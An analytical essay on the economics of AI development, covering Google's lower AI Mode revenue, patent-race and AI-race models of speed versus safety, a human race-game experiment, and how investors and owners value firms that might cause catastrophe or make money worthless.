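In October 2026 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged to investors that the fast growth of AI Mode, a conversational version of search, had held back revenue because of its "lower monetization". Finance.ua reports that managers said the same of the company's Gemini chatbot. Search revenue grew 12% year on year, down from 17% in the previous quarter. But according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*, Schindler named currency movements as the largest cause of the slowdown. Google had said in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, earned as much as the same searches without them.

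AI Mode can increase Google's total earnings even if it earns less per query than ordinary search, as long as it doesn't replace too many ordinary searches. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents and an AI Mode query earns 4 cents. If 100 AI Mode queries replace 60 ordinary searches, Google gains $4 and loses $6. If they replace only 30, it gains $4 and loses $3. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026) reports that Schindler said most AI Mode queries were additional ones. TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* (2026) notes that Google doesn't publish separate advertising figures for AI Mode, so nobody outside the company can check the net effect.

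Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (2026) argues that AI Mode matters more than the other causes Google gave, because currency swings are temporary, while AI Mode keeps growing. The author discloses that he runs a company that measures visibility in AI answers. His argument is plausible while the gap in earnings persists, but Google is adding advertisements to AI Mode and expects to narrow the gap.

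The admission also came five years after Google announced LaMDA, so it is only indirect evidence of why the company held the chatbot back. The little direct evidence of the motive concerns reputation. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, reportedly told staff that the company risked more than a start-up if its chatbot gave people false information, and so had to move more cautiously. The fear was reasonable, because early chatbots often made things up and people relied on Google for facts.

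The timing doesn't show whether Google was protecting its advertising or its reputation, because ChatGPT weakened both reasons to wait. Waiting no longer protected the advertising, and a mistake by Google became less shocking once ChatGPT had got the public used to chatbots that make mistakes. The two motives also overlap, since Google's reputation is valuable largely because of the advertising it supports. It would help to know whether Google was equally slow to release error-prone AI products that didn't compete with search.

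I think the replacement effect probably contributed to the delay, but there is little sign that Google was trying to suppress the technology. A company with that aim would hardly have published the transformer. Even if LaMDA was ready for the public when Google announced it, people waited only about 18 months longer before a newcomer released a comparable chatbot. Google doesn't appear to be holding AI back now either. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of $195–205 billion for 2026, and its cloud revenue, which AI can increase without displacing search advertisements, rose 103% in a year.

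### Do AI developers have old profits to protect?

Specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search business or other large source of profit to protect, although the cloud companies that own parts of them do have older products. They can therefore welcome income that would disappoint an established firm. TechCentral.ie cites a study of almost 1,900 websites in which visitors who came to online shops through ChatGPT advertisements brought in about $0.89 of revenue per visit in the US, compared with $2.45 for those who came through Google's. Part of the difference may be that people using a chatbot are less ready to buy. Advertisers will presumably pay less for these visitors, but any payment is a gain for OpenAI, while Google loses money if the same person would otherwise have clicked on a search advertisement.

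A developer with a successful model does have existing profits to lose. Suppose its current model earns $1 billion a month, and a successor would earn $1.5 billion a month but take all of the current model's customers. If rivals will match the successor on a fixed date, releasing it a month earlier adds $1.5 billion but loses $1 billion from the current model, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. A newcomer with an equally good model would gain the full $1.5 billion. This is the replacement effect, in the same proportions as in the first example.

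The incentive to hold back a successor should be weak as long as leads are short. Once rivals have matched the current model and competed away its profit, the developer has no profit left to protect and gains as much from the successor as a newcomer would. At the four-month lag Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models, this happens several times a year, but a developer with a two-year lead would have profits to protect for much longer. A developer can also keep selling the older model at a lower price to customers who don't need the newer one.

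## How rivals change the pace

A developer whose lead lasts four months soon has no old profit to protect, and rivals are always close behind it. The first reply to the stall argument was that such rivals make firms hurry even if the argument's premises are true. Economists have studied this idea since the late 1970s with models called patent races, in which firms spend money to be first to an invention and the winner gets most of the reward. In these models, rivalry speeds up development a great deal when the reward is large and much less when it is small.

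### A race for one prize

Glenn Loury published an early model of this kind in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed its treatment of costs in 1980. In Lee and Wilde's version, nobody knows when research will succeed. A firm chooses a success rate h and pays a running cost c(h) each year until somebody makes the discovery. A firm with a success rate of 0.2 a year would wait five years on average. The first to succeed gets a prize worth V, and the others get nothing. If the rivals' combined success rate is a and the discount rate is r, the firm's value is

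(hV − c(h)) / (r + h + a).

The top of the fraction is the firm's expected gain per year minus its spending. Dividing by r + h + a gives the total value today. The total shrinks when a rises, because a rival is then more likely to end the race first.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 5% a year, and research with a yearly success rate of h costs $100h² million a year, so doubling the success rate quadruples the cost. A firm with no rivals does best with a success rate of about 0.18, which means spending $3.2 million a year and waiting an expected 5.6 years. Waiting delays the prize, but there is no other firm to win it first.

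Now a second firm enters with the same costs and a success rate of 0.18. The first firm could lose everything by being slow, so its best response is to raise its rate to 0.30. The second firm then raises its rate to 0.34, and they eventually settle at 0.35 each, where neither gains by changing. Each spends $12.1 million a year, and the expected wait is 1.4 years.

Part of the improvement comes from having two research teams. If the two firms shared the prize and chose their spending together, each would pick a success rate of 0.14, and the expected wait would be 3.7 years. Rivalry cuts the wait further, to 1.4 years. It also reduces the firms' combined value at the start of the race to $61 million, compared with $73 million if they coordinated. One firm with no competitor would be worth $64 million.

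The race may still be good for everyone else, assuming the invention is harmless. If it were worth $500 million to society, five times its value to the winner, the best expected wait for society would be 1.5 years, almost exactly the wait the race produces.

The prize in these calculations is the winner's private return. If imitators took nine-tenths of it, the winner would keep only $10 million, and the expected waits would be much longer:

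| Prize to the winner | One firm | Two firms that coordinate | Two firms that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5.6 years | 3.7 years | 1.4 years |
| $10 million | 27 years | 16 years | 12 years |

Rivalry shortens the wait by about 60% when the prize is large and by about 25% when it is small. The exact figures depend on an invented cost curve, but they show why rivalry only partly answers the stall argument. Rivalry strengthens a firm's existing reason to do research, so it would have little effect if the winner could keep almost nothing.

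The effect of a new rival also depends on when firms pay for their research. In Loury's original version, each firm pays for all its research at the start and can't recover the money if it loses. Adding a rival then makes the other firms spend a little less, although somebody still succeeds sooner on average. A compute commitment that a developer must pay whether or not it wins resembles Loury's costs, while the salaries of researchers who could be let go are closer to Lee and Wilde's.

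### Followers who stop trying

In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors reported that innovation in British industries, measured by patents, rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an upside-down U pattern.

One explanation is that the effect of competition on innovation depends on whether the competitors are level. Suppose a leading firm earns $100 million a year and its follower earns nothing. If competition is mild, two level firms earn $40 million each, so a level firm gains $60 million by pulling ahead and a follower gains $40 million by catching up. Fierce competition might cut the profits of level firms to $5 million each. Pulling ahead would then be worth $95 million, but catching up only $5 million. Level firms therefore try harder when competition is fierce, and followers try less. If competition is very fierce, most industries end up with a leader and a follower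 that has little reason to catch up, so innovation falls overall.

In later patent-race models, where firms can see each other's progress, a firm that is far behind has another reason to give up. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough, the follower needs three, and each firm is equally likely to make the next one. The follower wins only if it makes the next three in a row, a chance of one in eight, so its chance at a $100 million prize is worth $12.5 million before costs. If it drops out, the leader can slow down. In the earlier example, a firm without a rival would cut its success rate from 0.35 to 0.18.

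Frontier AI seems closer to the case where rivals are level, because followers catch up quickly. This suggests that competition currently speeds up the leading developers. That could change if the cost of each new model drove most of them out of the market.

### Precautions as the price of speed

The firms in a patent race buy speed with money. Someone developing a dangerous technology may also be able to gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model of this trade-off from which much of the later work on AI races descends. (A journal published it in 2016.)

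Armstrong and his co-authors model a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much teams mind losing to each other.

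Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk.

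Knowing more can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the original numbers, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. Weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness, and a leader takes risks when it can see a rival just behind. However, adding teams reduces the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

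These percentages follow from invented values of µ and e, so they aren't estimates of real danger. The model shows how much safety the teams would give up to come first, but it has no dates, so it can't show how much sooner the AI would arrive.

### Racing towards an expected loss

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives teams no option to stay out of the race and includes no outcome in which nobody builds the AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask whether a firm would want to win. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

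A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by winning. Suppose a successful AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and each outcome has a probability of one half. The winner can expect to lose $50 billion, but a firm that lets a rival win can expect to lose $100 billion, because it risks the same catastrophe with no chance of the profit. If the rival will go ahead regardless, a firm is $50 billion better off winning the race, though both would be better off if nobody built AGI. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* points out that this could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule for everyone would remove the pressure to keep up.

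In this model, giving the firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When few firms compete, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Once the market reaches the critical size, the effect on safety reverses. Limiting everyone's computing power when few firms compete could therefore slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the argument further and claims that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to deploy. Let π be the probability that AGI is safe, V its value to the winner, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each player, and I the cost of deployment. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

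leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D.

The damage D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I. If π is one half and deployment costs $10 billion, leading is better for any V above $20 billion. But the leader comes out ahead overall only if V exceeds $20 billion plus D. With D at $200 billion, players would race at an expected loss for any V between $20 billion and $220 billion, a range that Tan calls the suicide region. A larger D would widen this range without making the players more cautious.

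A player that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. Going first then reduces the expected damage to itself by a tenth of D, or $20 billion. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if it earned nothing from AGI.

The weak point in Tan's comparison is its assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys immediately at the same level of risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for a year, and safety research raised π in the meantime, the damage would no longer cancel, and a larger D would be a reason to wait. Tan borrows the language of financial options, where waiting usually has value, but he derives these results by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for future work. He also cites a model by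 Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

### When firms can watch each other stop

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers in which firms can respond to each other's restraint. In the earlier one, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), two firms develop a technology at a fixed speed and can't restart once they stop. Further development raises a firm's profit but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

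A firm compares how much another month of development would raise its profit, if its rival stood still, with the risk of disaster that month would bring. If the gain is 3% and the risk is 2%, it continues. At some point the risk equals the gain. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Shared danger restrains these firms, unlike Tan's players, because one firm's restraint changes what the other does.

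This restraint depends on information and trust. If each firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fast enough detection solves this problem, but each firm then prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. A firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If both firms suspect this strongly enough, they race until disaster strikes, even if neither is a fanatic.

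*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) uses a different model, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances in the background at a constant speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year when they race, and by 2% a year when they advance no faster than safety research. If racing adds a constant risk of disaster of more than 2% a year, both are better off holding back, but they may race anyway. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms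 can develop technology in secret before releasing it, because a firm that races can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

In both models, disaster means only that the firms lose their profits. Firms that also cared about deaths or damage to other people would hold back more readily.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The models discussed so far give little indication of how many months rivalry might save. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to calculate this for the last stretch of AI development, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this stretch in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint value would extend it to 69 months.

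The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which is also his source for a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. He assumes that racing labs use half of their compute for research, and that a commercial prize for the winner makes up half of the industry's final value. He calculates that, for labs to choose that research share, a one-year head start would have to multiply a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. The 69 months is the model's result and depends on all these inputs.

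A delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. Gan calculates how much danger one more month must remove before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the month is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk of catastrophe) by 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. For each of N racing labs, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%,

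where r is the discount rate, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π here is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is three times the discount rate because a lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second covers its lower chance of winning the prize. Racing labs therefore turn down delays that would benefit them all.

The common rule cuts the research share to 0.06% of compute and the probability of catastrophe to 6%. Research still finishes in 69 months because Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By then there is about 2,900 times as much compute, so 0.06% of it is more than three times what the labs used for research at the start of the race. Investors probably would not keep doubling the stock of compute while labs used almost none of it to build better models. The labs in the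 model also earn nothing from customers during the race, unlike real developers.

The result also depends on the assumed danger. At a 25% probability of catastrophe, the best common rule uses 0.72% of compute for research, and Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months. If the industry could agree to a delay of at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 47%. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, labs would choose to go at least as fast as the assumed racing pace even without competition, so competition is no longer needed to explain that pace.

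Restraint by a single lab achieves little. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute. By the same formula, they finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. The University of Chicago reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, who find that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety. The labs in Gan's model also slow down, but not by much.

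Gan finds that perfect openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to consider all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some competition would remain. Even so, the result helps distinguish two effects of imitation: it can reduce the reward for inventing anything, as in the stall argument, and it can remove the reason to hurry.

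In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about safety controls and audits. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, since each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. In Gan's model, if the audits led every lab to raise the share of compute it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would feel safe enough to put the remaining 75% into research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would finish about two months sooner. The modeled labs can speed up easily because they lose nothing by moving compute from customers to research, whereas real companies would have to turn customers away to do the same.

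### People in a race game

None of these models is evidence of how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played competing technology companies. The analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a 100-point prize.

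A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. When the maximum was 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe only about 7, but people still often chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people who generally liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 80%.

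The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, being behind did not make that player more likely to choose Unsafe again.

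The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the models of AI races mostly concern dangers that everyone shares. Online volunteers in a short game are poor stand-ins for company boards, and current AI systems may be no better, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopted extreme strategies in the same game.

### Whether racing serves anyone's interest

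*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students, once they understand the dangers of superintelligence, ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, a rival will. Game theorists would describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

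Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Supporters of racing expect AGI soon and expect it to let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. They add that reaching AGI early would bring its benefits sooner, and that safety researchers need advanced systems to study.

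Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including some that would hurt the winner. A country might lose control of an AGI it built in haste, and a rival that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If they are right, racing while the other country holds back is worth less than 4, and possibly less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back.

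The best choice then depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose holding back together is still worth 3, racing alone is worth 2, racing together is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 3p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries can influence this probability through cooperation and perhaps deterrence, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

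Supporters of racing can answer that their rivals are already going as fast as they can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. In 2025 they didn't think a race to AGI was under way, because they count a country or company as racing only if it is mainly trying to get there before the others. By this definition, a company that hurries to serve paying customers isn't racing.

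The argument is harder to apply to companies than to countries. A developer has several competitors, and it can't negotiate treaties or deter anyone by force. It can also go out of business if it falls behind, and its owners would bear only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. With three independent rivals, each 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all of them do is 51%. If one racing rival is enough to start a race, then on the numbers above the developer would have almost no reason to prefer restraint.

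## Whether a firm would profit from radical AI at all

Most models of an AI race assume that the winner can enjoy the prize. According to the second half of the stall argument's third premise, this assumption may be wrong, because a radical enough technology might make money useless or kill the people who would have spent it.

### Valuing a company that might end the use of money

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, James Miller (2012) imagines a company that could earn trillions for its investors by creating AGI, but might also cause a technological singularity that destroys the value of money. In a reply published with the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson repeats some of Miller's examples: humanity dies out, new rulers redistribute wealth regardless of who owned it, or all minds merge into one. In each case the company's shares become worthless, as does everything else an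 investor could have bought.

Suppose a share has a 10% chance of paying $1,000, a 60% chance of paying nothing because the company fails, and a 30% chance of paying nothing because money no longer matters. The expected payoff is $100. But $100 in the bank also has a 30% chance of becoming worthless, so its expected payoff is only $70. Compared with a bank deposit that pays no interest, the share is worth

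aR / (1 − m) = (0.10 × $1,000) / 0.70 ≈ $143,

where a is the chance of success, R is the payoff, and m is the chance that money stops mattering. An investor choosing what to buy can therefore ignore the worlds without money. Someone choosing between buying the share and spending the money on a holiday can't, and should pay no more than $100.

Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic when he says that if the company kills everyone, its stock and its bonds will perform identically. Share prices are therefore poor evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors who bought at that price might have thought a catastrophe was impossible, or they might have thought it was fairly likely but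 irrelevant to which shares to buy.

Miller mainly worries that this way of valuing shares gives companies bad incentives. Suppose the company switches to a more reckless research plan. The chance of success stays at 10%, but the chance of ordinary failure falls from 60% to 40%, and the chance that money stops mattering rises from 30% to 50%. Nobody is more likely to get rich, yet compared with a bank deposit the share is now worth $200 instead of $143. Miller thinks such a company might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a design meant to keep AGI friendly to humans. Small shareholders have little reason to object, since one person's vote is very unlikely to change what the company does. Miller compares those who object anyway to people who accept Pascal's wager, giving up something real for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

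The size of this distortion depends on how savers behave. If they responded to the greater danger by saving less, interest rates would rise, and the share's price in today's dollars might not increase at all.

Hanson accepts Miller's logic but considers it extreme to assume that a single public company builds the entire system in one go and remakes the world before anyone can react. He also thinks private companies are more likely to take on ambitious, risky AI projects. By the figure he cites, 83.2% of private firms are run by a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider what happens if money loses its value. Anthropic is now a public company, but its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they can take their own survival into account even if other investors don't.

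For an owner whose decision determines whether the danger arises, the risk doesn't cancel out. Suppose a company with no rivals can earn $50 billion a year indefinitely from safe products, or $150 billion a year from radical ones that bring a yearly probability m of making money worthless. At a discount rate of 10%, the safe business is worth $500 billion, and the radical business is worth

$150 billion / (0.10 + m).

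With a 5% yearly risk, the radical business is worth $1 trillion. The risk would have to reach 20% a year before the safe business was worth as much. So if only money is at stake, an investment can be profitable even with quite a large chance of losing it all.

### If money survives but matters less

In a 2023 description of its corporate structure, OpenAI warned investors to think of an investment as something like a donation, because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The company also capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they put in, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Investors who really expected money to become meaningless would have had little reason to care about the change. A warning like this can also help to sell shares, since it implies that the product will transform the world.

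Even if money kept some of its value, an extra dollar could be less useful to investors whom AI had made richer. If AI made an investor's other income ten times larger, a payment of $1,000 might matter to them only as much as $100 does today. Shares that pay well mainly in such a world are therefore worth less to that investor than their expected payoff suggests. The effect reverses for someone whose job AI would replace. If that person's income fell to a tenth of what it is now, the same $1,000 might matter as much as $10,000 does today, and AI shares would be a form of insurance. Most large investors are probably closer to the first case, so the profits from radical AI would be worth less to them, though profits of trillions of dollars could still be worth pursuing.

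### Owners who would die too

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest example, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep what it has gained, and face no further risk.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and u(c) the satisfaction that a person gets from consuming c. Society should continue as long as

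u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ,

where u′(c) is the satisfaction from a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at six, based on how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or ten. Using AI is worthwhile at first, but as people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

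When to stop depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable, which Jones represents by γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature (γ) | Years before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
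|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A modest change in γ lowers the chance of extinction a person would accept from one in three to about one in 23. If γ is above 1, satisfaction also has an upper limit. With γ at 2, a life with unlimited wealth would be only a sixth better than an ordinary life today, so no amount of consumption would justify a risk of more than 14%.

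Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because they are then risking years of life to gain years of life. If AI would extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 60, a risk of death of up to one in three would not reduce their expected years of life. The curvature of utility doesn't affect this comparison.

Jones calculates what is best for people in general, but his assumptions can also be applied to the owner of an AI company. If γ is 2, someone who already consumes 100 times as much as the average person would gain so little from consuming more that they shouldn't accept even a 0.2% chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. If γ is 1, they could accept a 6% chance just to double their consumption. Wealthy founders who take large risks might therefore have an unusually low γ, but they might also think the danger is small,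 hope for a longer life, or want influence more than consumption. And if a rival will build the technology anyway, holding back wouldn't protect them, as in the models of shared catastrophe.

Limited liability makes shareholders less cautious about disasters short of extinction, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $15 billion. Insurance might close some of this gap if premiums rose with the danger. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, even the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

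### Taxes and seizure

A government might take the gains from radical AI by taxing them or taking over the company. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes as a possible risk to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Companies going public list many things that could hurt them, so this isn't a forecast.

An ordinary profit tax would have little effect on the choice between modest and radical technology. Suppose a company can earn $200 billion from its existing products, or spend an extra $100 billion on research and earn $1 trillion from a radical technology. If a tax takes half of all profit after research costs, the company keeps $100 billion in the first case and $450 billion in the second, so it still prefers radical research.

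Seizure is a greater threat because it would affect only the company that succeeded, after it had paid for the research. In this example, the radical project is still the better choice unless the chance of losing everything to seizure exceeds 70%. If the radical product were worth only $400 billion, a 25% chance of seizure would be enough to cancel its advantage.

The fear of a future tax can also make a company hurry. If it expects a tax to begin in 2030, launching a month earlier gives it another month of untaxed profit. The start of the tax then works like a patent's fixed expiry date. A company that feared seizure at a certain level of capability might instead advance quickly to just below that level and stop.

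### Whether slow deployment pays better

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask how a company should price an AI that can do people's jobs. In their model, one company has a monopoly on an AI that does the work of an occupation at half the cost of human labour. A company that cares only about profit follows Lerner's rule,

(P − MC) / P = 1/ε,

where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, the best price is 50% above cost.

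Lehr and Restrepo multiply the right side by a number M that represents the company's other motives. M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. It is lower if the company also cares about the overall benefit to society, because a lower price lets more customers use the AI. If the company also cares about displaced workers, M is higher, because a higher price slows the fall in their wages.

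They calculate prices for 525 US occupations, assuming that 4% of the remaining workers leave an affected occupation each year. If a job paid $20 an hour and the AI can do it for $10, the profit-maximising company starts with a markup of about 32%, or a price of $13.20. The markup can't be higher at first because the AI is competing with people who still do the job. As they leave, the markup rises to 50%, or a price of $15. A company that values $2 of benefit to society as much as $1 of its own profit charges about $11.50 at first and $12 in the long run.

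Lehr and Restrepo's "conservative" firm cares about profit and displaced workers but not about the wider benefit. It initially charges more than the profit-maximiser, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers, so it releases less of the technology while people are finding other jobs. Its concern for these workers fades as they find work, and it eventually charges the same $15 as the profit-maximiser.

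Gradual release therefore comes from concern for workers, while profit alone leads only to an ordinary monopoly markup. The monopolist starts selling at once but restricts output. By the model's demand curve, customers buy about 3.5 times as much work at $13.20 as they did at $20, and would buy eight times as much if the AI were sold at cost. The model assumes the AI has already been invented and leaves out existential risk, so its results don't directly apply to how fast to do the research. A profit-maximiser in this position would still want the AI sooner, because it would lose the markup for every month of delay.

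Slow release could still be profitable if angry workers would otherwise persuade the government to tax or seize the company. Lehr and Restrepo allow for this when they say that a firm may limit disruption to reduce discontent. Their own recommendation is that AI companies with a lot of market power should charge close to cost, except perhaps at the very beginning, and they argue against further taxes on AI because monopoly prices already protect workers at customers' expense. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

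No developer has the monopoly that the model assumes. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. A developer that restricted its output to keep prices high would probably lose customers to a rival. In one extension of the model, Lehr and Restrepo find that competition among several AI firms pushes prices towards cost and increases output.

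### Whether narrower tools would earn enough

A company might avoid all these dangers by selling useful AI without trying to build anything radical. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that most companies using machine learning rely on simple models, because a competent data scientist wouldn't use a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. Its advice to hire people and buy tools that complement them depends on people having a comparative advantage in work such as planning, and machines in work such as analysing huge numbers of images.

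This is a reasonable account of most companies, which buy AI rather than develop it. The developers' own sales also support it to some extent. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $376 million in early 2025, when it released its programming tool Claude Code, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). It made an operating profit of just under $1 billion that quarter. Writing software is a large market, but it is only one part of mental work.

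With such short leads, though, a developer can't sell the same tool for long. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic would have lost less than that share of its sales if it had stopped releasing models six months earlier, because many customers who switched from older Claude models to newer ones would have kept paying for the older ones. But competitors would have taken some of those customers. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar.

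The market for cheap, adequate models is already large. On the developer platform Vercel, open-weight models handled more than half of all text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there. Customers evidently pay much more for better models, which fits the forum post's concession about the best software products.

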